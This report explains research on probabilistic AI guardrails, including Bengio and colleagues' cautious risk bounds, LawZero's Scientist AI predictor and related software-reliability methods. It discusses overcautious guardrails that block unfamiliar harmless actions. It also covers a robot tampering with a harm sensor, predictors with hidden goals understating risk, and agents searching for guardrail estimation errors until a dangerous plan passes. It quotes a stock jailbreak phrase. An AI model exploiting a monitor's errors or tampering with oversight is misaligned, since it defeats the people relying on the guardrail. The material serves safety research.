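The proposition guarantees that N exists but gives no way to calculate it, so a user never knows whether the bound has started to hold. The wait can be long when theories make similar predictions. For example, telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time takes about 23,000 tosses, on average, to reach odds of a hundred to one. Before N, the rule can underestimate the probability of harm, because a true theory that predicts disaster may have such a low posterior that a milder theory has the larger product.

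### A bound for data that change

When an agent acts, its observations are rarely independent, because each action affects what it sees next. The paper's remaining results drop the independence assumption and also allow theories that make identical predictions about the data but disagree about harm. Here the posterior of the true theory may never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall below a certain bound.

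The coin example illustrated the reason with two theories. For the general proof, let W be 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory T. Suppose each theory j has posterior w_j and gives the next observation z the probability p_j(z). By Bayes' rule, the new value of W after seeing z is

W_new = [sum over all theories j of w_j × p_j(z)] / [w_T × p_T(z)].

The average of the new W is the sum, over all possible observations z, of its value after z times the probability of z. The data come from T, so that probability is p_T(z), which cancels the same term in the denominator and leaves w_T. The numerators add up to the sum of w_j × p_j(z) over all theories and observations, which is 1 because each theory's probabilities add up to 1 and so do the posteriors. The average is therefore 1/w_T, which is the old W. If other theories allow observations that T rules out, the average is lower. In both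 cases the average is at most the old W, so W is a supermartingale.

Ville's inequality then implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of T never falls below δ times its prior (Proposition 4.2 in the paper).

Bengio and colleagues give an example showing that no general argument can do appreciably better. Suppose T gives the first observation a 5% chance of being a 1, a rival theory gives it a 100% chance, and both make the same predictions about all later observations. If T is true, a 1 appears 5% of the time, and the posterior of T then falls to roughly a twentieth of its prior. It stays there because no later observation can distinguish the theories.

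Proposition 4.3 turns this floor into a bound on harm. Since w(T) is at least δ times the prior of T, the true risk h(T) is at most w(T) × h(T) divided by that floor. Nobody knows which theory is T, but the largest product w × h of any theory is at least as large as w(T) × h(T). The true risk is therefore at most

(largest w × h) / (δ × prior of T)

with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step. Because the divisor is usually small, the result is often above 1, which is useless as a limit on a probability.

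Proposition 4.5 gives a stronger bound by using only theories that count as plausible. The rule ranks theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a certain fraction, called the *mass cut-off*, of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. The rule can stop at the first theory that fails, because every later theory has an equal or lower posterior and is compared with a larger total. The *cautious bound* is the highest probability of harm given by any theory that the rule keeps.

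If the mass cut-off is below δ times the prior of T, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the cautious bound is at least as high as the true risk at every step and for every action. Proposition 4.2 implies that, with this probability, the posterior of T never falls below δ times its prior, so it stays above the cut-off. The combined posterior of any group of theories is at most 1, so T passes the test and stays in the set. The highest risk in the set is therefore at least the risk under T.

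Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda had proved a similar result in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), where the theories describe a human whom the system is learning to imitate. The symbol α is the mass cut-off in the 2025 conference paper but the release threshold in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper.

### An example with three theories

Suppose the laboratory robot is about to heat its flask, and three theories of the reaction remain. Each had a prior of 1/3, and earlier experiments produced the posteriors below.

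| Theory | Posterior | Probability of explosion | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Fragile | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.0040 |
| Volatile | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.0120 |

The *posterior predictive probability* is the average risk over all theories, weighted by each theory's posterior probability. Here it is the sum of the products, 0.0169. About 70% of it comes from the Volatile theory, which is probably false.

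With a mass cut-off of 0.05, the rule keeps Stable. It also keeps Fragile, because 0.08 is more than 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049, but drops Volatile, because 0.02 is less than 0.05 × 1. The cautious bound is therefore 0.05. The cut-off must be below δ × 1/3, so δ must be above 0.15, and the confidence is just under 85%.

With a cut-off of 0.01, the rule also keeps Volatile. Confidence rises by 12 percentage points, to just under 97%, but the cautious bound on risk becomes twelve times as high, at 0.6.

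The other two propositions are less useful here. The rule in Proposition 3.3 selects Volatile and gives 0.6, but without a stated confidence, because nobody knows whether N observations have arrived. Proposition 4.3 gives 0.012 / 0.05 = 0.24 at 85% confidence and 1.2 at 97%.

Whichever of the three theories is true, there is at least an 85% probability that the cautious bound will never fall below the true risk, however long the robot works. Someone who trusts the prior would assign a 98% probability, the combined posterior of Stable and Fragile, to the less demanding claim that the bound of 0.05 holds.

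If the release threshold were 2%, a guardrail that used the posterior predictive probability would let the robot heat the flask, and one that used either cautious bound would stop it. An assessor who fully trusts the posterior should prefer the average, since 1.69% is then the actual chance of an explosion. The cautious bound is for an assessor who doubts the prior. If she had started with a prior of 0.1 for Volatile and 0.45 for each of the others, the same evidence would give a posterior predictive probability of 0.77% instead of 1.69%. To keep her confidence at just under 97% even if Volatile is true, she would have to lower the cut-off to 0.003. The rule would then still keep Volatile, whose posterior would be 0.0045, and the cautious bound would still be 0.6.

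Keeping several theories also offers some protection against tampering. Suppose one theory defines harm as an explosion, and another as an explosion that the laboratory's sensor records. While the sensor works, no data can distinguish them. If the robot disabled the sensor and caused an explosion, the data would favour the wrong definition, because the records would show no harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that with a low enough cut-off, both definitions very probably stay in the plausible set until the sensor fails. If the correct theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can therefore block the first attempt.

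### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules by simulating a standard bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between the arms of a slot machine. There are 10 arms, and the agent can see which of 10 features each arm has. A hidden list determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of listed features it has, and random noise is added to each reward. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists is a theory. The agent starts with equal priors, updates them after every reward, and tends to choose arms that it expects to give high rewards.

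If a reward exceeds a certain limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The agent therefore courts danger by doing its job well, which Bengio and colleagues compare to a conflict between profit and safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and it also ends if the guardrail rejects every arm. They ran 10,000 episodes for each setting and compared four guardrails, each of which rejects an arm if its estimated chance of an explosion exceeds the release threshold:

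| Guardrail | Estimate of the risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The risk under the true theory, which a real guardrail would not know | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at a threshold of 0.1 |
| Posterior predictive | The average over all theories | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones, and generally less reward than the cheating guardrail |
| Proposition 3.3 | The risk under the theory with the largest product | Very cautious, although its assumption of independent data is false here |
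| Proposition 4.5 | The cautious bound | Depends strongly on the mass cut-off |

Even the cheating guardrail fails at a threshold of 0.1 because small risks accumulate. An agent that took a 10% risk at each of 25 steps would have a 93% chance of dying.

With the cautious bound, a mass cut-off near 1 keeps little more than the most probable theory, so the guardrail rarely rejects an arm and the agent often dies. A cut-off near 0 keeps so many theories that the guardrail rejects almost every arm, and the agent earns very little reward. In between, the results resemble those of the posterior predictive guardrail, sometimes worse on both deaths and reward and sometimes better on both. In this experiment, the theorem's more cautious bound did not reliably give a better trade-off between safety and reward than simply averaging over the theories.

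Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the cautious bound held, meaning that it was at least as high as the true risk, for an agent that picked arms at random, with no guardrail and no explosions. For large cut-offs, the bound held much more often than the theorem guarantees. That is a weak comparison, because with a prior of 1/1,024 for each theory, the theorem guarantees nothing unless the cut-off is below about 0.001, and 95% confidence requires a cut-off below 0.00005. At cut-offs this small, the guardrail probably lets the agent do very little.

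The average success rate also hid a serious weakness. Among arms with a true explosion probability of 0.5, a large cut-off usually led to an underestimate. The bound held often overall because it overestimated the risk of safer arms. An operator who checked only how often the bound held would see a good record, even though the guardrail was wrong about the arms most likely to kill the agent.

The experiment tests the decision rules under favourable conditions. A computer can go through all 1,024 theories and calculate the posterior exactly, and the true theory is always one of them. Neither will be true for a guardrail on a general-purpose AI agent.

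### Overcaution

Bengio and colleagues list as their first open problem that the bound may greatly overestimate risk. They note that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from a harmless action. For example, a theory might match the true one on everything that has happened so far, but predict that the laboratory will explode the first time anyone uses a triangular flask. Experiments with round flasks would provide no evidence against this theory.

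A realistic prior makes this problem severe. Bengio suggests giving each theory a prior that halves with every extra bit needed to write it down. If the true theory takes 100 bits, its prior is roughly 10⁻³⁰, and for 95% confidence the mass cut-off has to be below about 4 × 10⁻³². Suppose the clause about triangular flasks takes another 20 bits. The false theory's prior is then about a millionth of the true theory's, and the ratio between their posteriors stays the same until someone uses a triangular flask. A millionth is far above the cut-off, so the guardrail keeps the false theory and forbids triangular flasks permanently. One could write a similar theory about almost any new action.

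The low cut-off causes few problems where data can distinguish between the theories. If a false theory gives each observation half the probability that the true one does, about 105 observations are enough to push it below the cut-off, even if both began with the same prior. The guardrail therefore learns quickly about familiar kinds of action, but it may never approve an unfamiliar one. People would most want a bound on unfamiliar actions, and a highly capable system would create most of its value through them.

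Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) introduced the idea with an idealised agent that plans for the worst case. The agent collects its most probable world models until they cover a set share of its posterior, such as 95%, then chooses the plan whose worst-case reward across those models is highest. This makes it avoid anything new, so it can also defer to a mentor, who may be human. It defers when a model of the mentor, drawn at random from its posterior, seems likely to earn sufficiently more reward than its own cautious plan. When the mentor uses a triangular flask and nothing explodes, the agent can discard the false theory.

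Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause an event of a given kind. Designers do not have to specify which event they fear, as long as it belongs to a broad class they chose in advance.

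This solves part of the problem, but the mentor takes over the risk of trying new things and needs some other way to judge what is safe. The theorem also applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent will probably not be the first to cause a good event in the chosen class either. Like the cautious bound, the agent needs a posterior that nobody can compute in general.

Another source of overcaution is ignoring the risks of refusing to act. A patient may die whether or not an AI system recommends a treatment. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design therefore compares the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it, and blocks the answer only if giving it adds too much risk.

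### From a theorem to a working guardrail

The theorems treat the posterior as known. Computing it exactly would mean multiplying each theory's prior by the probability that theory gives to the data, then summing over all theories, and there are far too many. Bengio proposes training a neural network to generate theories with frequencies that match their posterior probabilities. One method, the generative flow network, needs this product only for the theories it generates and never needs the sum. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* reports that researchers have used such methods to approximate posteriors over causal theories, but only in narrow domains and with theories short enough for a small network to write out.

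Bengio distinguishes three kinds of error such a network can make. If it gets the probabilities of the right theories slightly wrong, developers can measure the errors and allow for them. If it includes false theories, the guardrail becomes too cautious, but the network still has the true theory. The serious error is to omit a plausible theory. In the flask example, a network that omitted Volatile would give a posterior predictive probability of 0.005 and a cautious bound of at most 0.05, and its output would not show that it was missing a theory under which the chance of explosion is 60%.

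Sampling more theories from the same network does not reveal the ones it has missed, because it almost never generates them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares the search for theories to finding all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, which gives the height of its current location. A searcher can guess from the terrain where other peaks might be, but cannot be sure of having found them all.

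Their partial remedy is to give the system every theory that humans have published and have it check each one against the data. A plausible theory would then be missing only if scientists had missed it too. If this worked, the guardrail would detect any hazard that follows from a published theory the data have not ruled out. That would be quite useful, but less so for an AI system that invents new chemistry, where the danger may depend on a mechanism nobody has described.

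Even with a good posterior, the guardrail has to find the plausible theory that predicts the highest risk of harm each time the agent proposes an action. Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. The obvious method is to have a network search for theories that predict harm, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Bengio would prefer a proof, an approach he credits to Dalrymple. A computer could divide the theories into groups, prove an upper limit on the risk within each group, discard the groups whose limit is low enough, and subdivide the rest. The result would be a proof certificate about the posterior, so the formal-proof and probabilistic programmes may end up needing the same tools.

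A complete theory of everything relevant to an action would also be too large to write down or search for. People reason with partial explanations, such as "the seal might fail when the flask gets hot", and Bengio and colleagues hope to derive bounds from these. They have not yet done so, and Proposition 4.5 still requires a prior for one complete and correct theory. They also leave open how to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into an event with a probability. Bengio suggests training a network to treat sentences as statements that can be true or false, with a probability for each possible formal reading.

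The last open problem is that an agent may exploit approximation error in the guardrail's estimates. An agent might consider a thousand plans and propose the most rewarding one that passes the guardrail. If the estimates are sometimes too low and dangerous plans earn the most reward, the agent will tend to choose plans whose risk the guardrail has underestimated, even if the estimates are right on average. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* recommends putting a confidence interval around each estimate and applying a stricter threshold when the interval is wide. This helps with errors that the interval captures, but an agent that searches hard enough may find errors that fall outside it. It also assumes that the network has learned to approximate the posterior, which depends on how developers train it.

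## Whether a trained predictor will report the posterior honestly

A network trained to approximate the posterior can be inaccurate because it had too little training, or biased because it had the wrong kind. A chatbot trained on human writing may repeat common errors, and one that developers reward for pleasing users may flatter them. Bengio and colleagues worry most that such training gives a network goals that nobody specified, which they call implicit agency. A network with a goal might understate the risk of actions that serve that goal. Their 2026 paper, which reports no experiments, sets out a design meant to prevent this and a theorem about how often training would still go wrong.

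### Keeping claims apart from facts

Suppose a brochure states that a flask's seal holds at 200°C. A language model trained to continue text learns that brochures contain such sentences. In the Scientist AI design, a preparatory step called epistemic contextualisation turns the sentence into a record that the manufacturer made this claim, with its source and date. The record is true even if the claim is false. Only direct measurements, proven statements and the outputs of programs that someone has run enter the data as facts.

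The predictor then has to estimate the probability that the seal holds, which is an unobserved variable. If the manufacturer would print the claim 90% of the time when the seal holds and 60% of the time when it doesn't, the brochure should raise a prior of 50% to only 60%.

During training, a component called the Explainer proposes unobserved statements that might account for each record. When the record is a claim, these must include the claimed statement itself as a possible fact, so the predictor is trained to judge facts even in fields where nearly all the data are claims. Bengio and colleagues assume that explanations based on facts will fit the data better than explanations that treat each claim separately, because one fact can explain many claims by different people. They also assume that the predictor will interpret factual sentences as people intend, and suggest testing this with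 paraphrases, translations and contradictions.

They specify the sorting step only by its requirements and give no algorithm for it. Sorting mistakes could be serious, because Bayesian updating treats a recorded fact as certain. If the brochure's claim were recorded as a fact, the exact posterior would give it a probability of 1, and no later evidence could lower that. It is also unclear in some cases what counts as a fact. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* lists the link between smoking and lung cancer among factual statements. Both are well established, but they are conclusions drawn from many measurements, so somebody has to decide when a conclusion is secure enough to count as a fact.

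### Training without a stake in the outcome

A predictor could also be accurate by making its predictions come true. LawZero's example is a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that training never reward, penalise or select a predictor because of the consequences of releasing its answers. The data stay fixed throughout a training run, and developers may not choose between two versions of the network based on which did better after release. They may record what happened after release only as data for a later run.

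Even a perfectly accurate predictor could steer the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and the probability of a step to the right equals whatever the predictor announces, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. Every announcement in this range is correct, so the predictor could influence where the marker goes by choosing which probability to announce.

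To rule this out, Bengio and colleagues define a predictor as *consequence-invariant* if it gives the same answers after any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and the prior unchanged. Swapping left and right in the example is one such relabelling, so a consequence-invariant predictor that announces a 70% chance of a step to the right at position 3 must announce a 70% chance of a step to the left at position −3. It therefore cannot steer the marker towards position 5 from everywhere, since that would mean pushing right at both 3 and −3. It could still steer towards position 0, which is its own mirror image.

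Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant. A half-trained network will make lopsided errors, so they do not expect it to have this property. They require only that the training process treat a predictor and its relabelled version alike, and they admit that this requirement is difficult to test from a system's behaviour.

Sometimes more than one forecast would be correct if released. A forecast that a bank will fail may lead customers to withdraw their money, so forecasts of 2% and 95% would each be accurate. In the design, ordinary code outside the network chooses between them by written criteria, such as preferring the one that makes harm less likely. The system still influences the outcome, but through a rule that people can read.

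### A guardrail that compares releasing with withholding

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and its *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail asks the predictor for two probabilities of the harm event and calculates

increase = log-odds of harm if the answer is released − log-odds of harm if it is withheld.

If the increase in the log-odds of harm reaches the release threshold, the system returns a symbol meaning "no prediction". In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would cause harm. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm from about −4.60 to −0.85, an increase of 3.75.

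Log-odds give great weight to proportional changes in small risks. A rise from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 increases the log-odds by 2.3, while a rise from 30% to 50% increases them by only 0.85. A threshold of 1 would block an answer with the first increase and release one with the second, although the second adds over 200 times as much probability of harm. Designers who want to limit the total probability of harm would have to set a limit on it as well. Bengio and colleagues also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and say that settings where withholding is itself risky need a separate analysis.

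The guardrail depends on the predictor it is supposed to check, so a predictor that consistently understates the harm its answers do will pass its own guardrail. The paper's main theorem is about how likely training is to produce such a predictor.

### Theorem 5.26

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if deploying it behind its own guardrail raises the log-odds of the harm event by more than a chosen limit, A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. A_safe applies to the whole deployment, unlike the release threshold, which applies to each answer. The definition uses probabilities from the exact posterior, not from the predictor.

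Training starts from random weights and processes the data in a random order, so it has some probability of producing a dangerous predictor. The share of dangerous predictors among random starting networks says little about this, because a network that knows nothing can hardly carry out a harmful plan. Bengio and colleagues therefore sort predictors into *loss bands*, groups whose training loss is about the same. The loss measures how far a predictor is from the posterior. They then define two quantities:

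- **R_shell** is the share of dangerous predictors within a loss band before training, taken from the band where that share is highest.
- **C_bad** is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within any band, at any step.

The proof takes three lines. Write P₀ for probabilities before training and P_t for probabilities after t steps:

- P_t(dangerous) = the sum over all bands B of P_t(B) × P_t(dangerous, given B).
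- P_t(dangerous, given B) ≤ C_bad × P₀(dangerous, given B) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.
- The probabilities P_t(B) add up to 1, so P_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

In this invented example, C_bad is 50 and the dangerous shares are in parts per billion.

| Loss band | Trained predictors in the band | Dangerous share before training | Highest dangerous share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1% | 1 | 50 |
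| Middle | 9% | 4 | 200 |
| Low | 90% | 2 | 100 |

R_shell is 4 parts per billion, so the theorem gives a bound of 200 parts per billion. Weighting the last column by the share of trained predictors in each band gives a tighter figure of about 109 parts per billion.

This is simple algebra, and it would hold equally for any objects sorted into groups. The formal condition on training is also weak, since it requires only that some finite C_bad exist. In the example, a C_bad of one billion would satisfy it whatever training did, because it would allow every dangerous share to rise to 100%. The bound would then be 4, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. In announcing the paper, LawZero (2026) said that the chance of training a dangerous system is extremely small under clearly stated conditions. The theorem supports this only if C_bad × R_shell is extremely small, and that needs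 a separate argument.

Bengio and colleagues give a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. If training converges on the posterior, and a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe, the trained system becomes safe in the limit. Theorem 5.26 adds a bound that holds at every step before the limit.

### Whether dangerous predictors are rare

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that screens replies from a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to approve 100 damaging replies to each, making 10,000 errors in all. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

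This figure depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. Suppose that one predictor in a thousand ignores whether a question about harm concerns sending a reply or blocking it. Its two estimates would always be equal, so the estimated increase in harm from sending the reply would always be zero and its guardrail would approve everything. This single flaw would produce all 10,000 errors, and the dangerous share of predictors could be near one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues say that their figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. They also require training to include questions about harm, so this flaw would raise the loss. Whether training then removes it depends partly on how much weight those questions carry.

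An appendix replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument. It treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with roughly as many dimensions as there are possible questions. If 10,000 of a million dimensions matter for a particular harm and the direction is random, on average 1% of the squared error falls on those 10,000, and the chance that 2% or more does is below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. But real networks do not err in random directions, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the argument can fail if harmful errors lie along directions in which predictors vary easily without changing their loss.

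The argument for a small C_bad is that training has no signal that points towards harm. Consequence-invariance is not used in the proof of the theorem, but it is the main reason to expect little enrichment. Dangerous predictors could still become more common by accident, if danger correlates with something the training algorithm responds to, such as the shape of the loss around a network. Such a correlation is plausible. Catastrophes are rare in most data, so a general tendency to understate them adds little to the loss and may be easier to learn than accurate estimates. Very large enrichment factors are also normal in training, which reliably produces accurate networks even though they are extremely rare among random ones. Whether C_bad is small therefore depends on whether danger comes with accuracy or with some other property that training favours.

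Bengio and colleagues point out that experiments can refute the claim that R_shell is small but cannot certify it. Researchers could collect many predictors with similar losses and search each for dangerous behaviour. Finding many dangerous ones would refute the claim. If they found none, they would need to have searched about three billion predictors to support a share of one in a billion, by the rule of three. Sampling the right predictors is also hard, because randomly initialised networks almost never have a loss as low as trained ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest using methods from statistical physics to sample them, and concede that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice. Outside testers would also need access to the company's training process.

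### Harms the theorem leaves out

The theorem is useful only for harms that a predictor is unlikely to cause by chance. One wrong estimate is enough for the laboratory robot from earlier sections to blow up its flask. Predictors that make one such error may be common in every loss band, so R_shell could be large and the bound useless. Bengio and colleagues therefore exclude honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power. They also exclude deliberate misuse and leave open whether the posterior reflects the hazard. If the data contain nothing about a new reaction, the posterior may give it a low probability of explosion, and a predictor that matches the posterior will count as safe by definition. Bengio and colleagues also assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would stay within A_safe over a whole deployment. They need this assumption because many acceptable answers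 can add up to an unacceptable risk.

They also exclude hostile queries, deliberately manipulated training data, groups of interacting predictors, and agents built on top of a predictor. The last exclusion matters because the design puts all goal-directed behaviour in the surrounding code. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum note on the earlier Scientist AI proposal, points out that no theorem about training can prove that nobody will add such code.

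A network may also contain information that it never expresses in words. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information *eliciting latent knowledge*. The Explainer outputs its reasons as sentences, and the predictor must assign probabilities to them, which helps with knowledge that can be verbalised. Bengio and colleagues say this only partly solves the problem. They argue that a hidden goal would still have to appear as a coordinated pattern of errors, so the argument again depends on R_shell and C_bad.

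### Calibration when the risk is very small

A predictor can be safe in the sense of Theorem 5.26 without being accurate. One that answered 50% to every question would probably count as safe, because its answers would be useless for causing harm. The case for accuracy depends on a separate assumption that, with enough training, the predictor's answers approach the posterior on nearly all the questions it will face.

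The gap in that assumption is measured as a difference in probability, but the guardrail uses log-odds. Suppose the posterior gives a 0.1% risk of harm if an answer is released and 0.01% if it is withheld. A predictor that gives 0.01% in both cases is off by less than one in a thousand, but it misses a tenfold increase in the odds of harm. For rare harms, the predictor's error has to be small relative to the risk, which is much harder to achieve and check.

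Common tests of calibration have the same weakness. Language models do not directly supply a probability that a statement is true because, as LawZero explains, their built-in probabilities describe which words are likely to come next. A tester therefore has to get the probability another way, such as by asking the model for it, and can then compare it with the outcome. A standard measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

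Suppose an event happens one time in a thousand. A forecaster who reports that probability has an expected Brier score of 0.000999, where lower is better. One who reports one in a million understates the risk a thousandfold, but has an expected score only 0.000001 higher. A good average score on forecasting questions or quizzes is therefore compatible with dangerous errors about rare harms. A logarithmic score penalizes the understatement more, but only when the event occurs, so detecting the error takes as long a record as ordinary testing does.

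This evidence is even harder to collect for a guardrail. When it blocks an answer, nobody learns whether the answer would have caused harm, and when it releases one, nobody learns what would have happened without it. Developers could release and withhold answers at random to estimate how releasing them affects the rate of harm, but only where mistakes would do little damage.

Developers could test this more directly on problems small enough for a computer to calculate the posterior exactly, such as the exploding bandit with its 1,024 theories. They could train a network on such a problem and compare its log-odds with the correct ones, including for the rarest explosions. This would show whether the training method works at low probabilities, but not whether it still works on questions about the whole world. Bengio and colleagues list approximating the posterior efficiently, with calibrated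 uncertainty, as future work.

Good calibration on ordinary questions also gives little protection against an agent that searches for the guardrail's errors. Suppose that every plan an agent considers would raise the log-odds of harm by 3, while the release threshold is 1. The guardrail's estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.5. A plan then passes only if the guardrail underestimates the increase by at least four standard deviations, which happens about once in 32,000 plans. An agent has a 27% chance of finding a plan that passes if it tries 10,000, and a 96% chance if it tries 100,000.

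This predictor has no goals and does not plan its errors. The coordination comes from the agent's search, which is among the hostile queries that Theorem 5.26 does not cover. LawZero expects familiar language-model jailbreaks to work less well on a Scientist AI, because it would treat "ignore all previous instructions" as just something that someone wrote. That should help against attacks that rely on obedience, but an agent can search for numerical errors without the predictor obeying anything.

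### LawZero's resources and plans

Bengio thinks a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. This makes the programme expensive, especially because the 2026 design trains the predictor from scratch on sorted data instead of starting from an existing language model. LawZero began in June 2025 with US$30 million, and The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* put the total above US$35 million after a grant later that year.

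In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced much larger sums for LawZero. BetaKit reported that LawZero had secured C$300 million, but LawZero (2026) describes the funding as "up to" that amount. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives the shares as C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and build computing infrastructure in Canada.

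Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* says that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They would first be used to check the actions of other companies' models, including Claude and Gemini, and block any actions that seem too likely to cause harm.

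## The case for treating a proof as evidence with a probability of being flawless

A certificate's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its world model, and a cautious bound holds only if the true theory is among those considered. An assessor who is 99% sure that such a condition is met still has to decide whether to let the system run. Software reliability researchers, many of them at City, University of London, have worked on this problem since the early 1990s, when experts could not agree on how reliable the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor was. They treat a proof as evidence that raises the probability that the software will never fail, and the assessor combines that probability with the results of testing and use to calculate risk.

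### What a proof is evidence for

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call software *perfect* if it will never suffer a critical failure, however much it is used. They avoid the word "correct" because people judge correctness against detailed requirements, which are often wrong. The *probability of perfection* is an assessor's probability that a piece of software will never fail in its intended use.

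Suppose the laboratory robot has an interlock, a small program that cuts power to the heater when the flask gets too hot. Its developers prove that it cuts the power whenever the temperature reading exceeds 300°C. If this kind of flask breaks at 250°C, the interlock is imperfect even though the proof is valid. It could also be imperfect because the compiler mistranslated the program or the proof checker accepted a faulty step. Littlewood and Rushby therefore weigh a proof together with other evidence, such as tests without failures and reasons to think that the specification captures the real requirement. They consider a probability of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for software that has passed this kind of scrutiny. If a test then reveals a failure, it disproves the claim of perfection, and the developers have to replace the component.

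Believing that software may be perfect is different from believing that it fails extremely rarely. The *probability of failure on demand* (pfd) is the chance that a system fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is needed. One expert might think that a program is so simple and so well verified that it may have no faults. Another might think that a complex program certainly has faults, but that they cause a failure less than once in a million demands. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect experts to be more comfortable with the first kind of judgement, because people are very poor at estimating the extreme tails of distributions. The difference also matters over long use, because a program with a pfd of one in a million will almost certainly fail at some point in ten million demands,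 while a perfect one never will.

### What doubt costs

Suppose an assessor is willing to state only one belief, that the pfd is at most y, and has doubt x about it. Bishop and colleagues worked out the highest probability of failure on the next demand that is consistent with this belief:

- With probability 1 − x, the pfd is at most y, so the worst value is y.
- With probability x, the pfd is above y, and the worst value is 1.

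The average of these is (1 − x) × y + x × 1, which equals

x + y − xy.

This is nearly the same as Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 rule for doubtful assumptions, which adds x and y. Subtracting the small term xy avoids counting the same failures twice.

The certificate for the four-state machine gave a probability of harm of at most 0.00011 per run. If the assessor has 1% doubt about the table of probabilities behind it, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.00011 − 0.0000011, or about 0.0101. This weakens the bound from about one in 9,000 to about one in 99. A certificate ten times as tight would only lower the figure to 0.0100, while halving the doubt would lower it to 0.0051. Once a proof is reasonably tight, checking the world model is therefore more useful than tightening the proof further.

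For the three theories about the flask, the cautious bound was 0.05 and δ was about 0.15, so the formula gives 0.05 + 0.15 − 0.0075, or about 0.19. But δ covers only the chance that misleading data push the true theory out of the plausible set, assuming that one of the three theories is true. If the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that none of them is, her total doubt is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.235, and the formula gives about 0.27. She may also doubt whether a trained network has calculated the posteriors accurately, or whether "explosion" covers the harms that matter.

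The formula ignores useful information when the assessor knows more than one number. If she trusted the posterior over the three theories, she could use their average risk, 0.0169, instead. The worst-case figure is meant for assessors who cannot defend such a detailed posterior.

Bishop and colleagues found their result disappointing. To claim a failure probability of one in 1,000, an assessor has to be 99.91% confident that the pfd is below one in 10,000, and experts can rarely justify that much confidence before a system has been used. Assessors can get more useful figures by putting a simple, proved component in front of a complex one, or by updating their beliefs as the system operates without failing.

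### A learned component behind a proved gate

Engineers often back up one complex component with another, but they cannot calculate the chance that both will fail by multiplying the two failure probabilities. In experiments, programs written by separate teams have tended to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands may therefore fail together far more often than once in a million.

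Littlewood and Rushby showed that multiplication does work if one factor is the probability that the second component is imperfect. Suppose a neural network plans the laboratory robot's steps, and a small proved program acts as a gate that blocks any dangerous step. Let p_A be the probability that the planner proposes a dangerous step on a randomly chosen run, and p_B the probability that the gate is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

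1. Harm occurs only if the planner proposes a dangerous step and the gate lets it through. A perfect gate never does, so the gate has to be imperfect.
2. Assume, as the worst case, that an imperfect gate lets every dangerous step through. The probability of harm is then at most the probability that the planner proposes a dangerous step *and* the gate is imperfect.
3. If p_A is known, learning that the gate is imperfect says nothing about whether the planner will propose a dangerous step on this run. The probability of both is therefore p_A × p_B.

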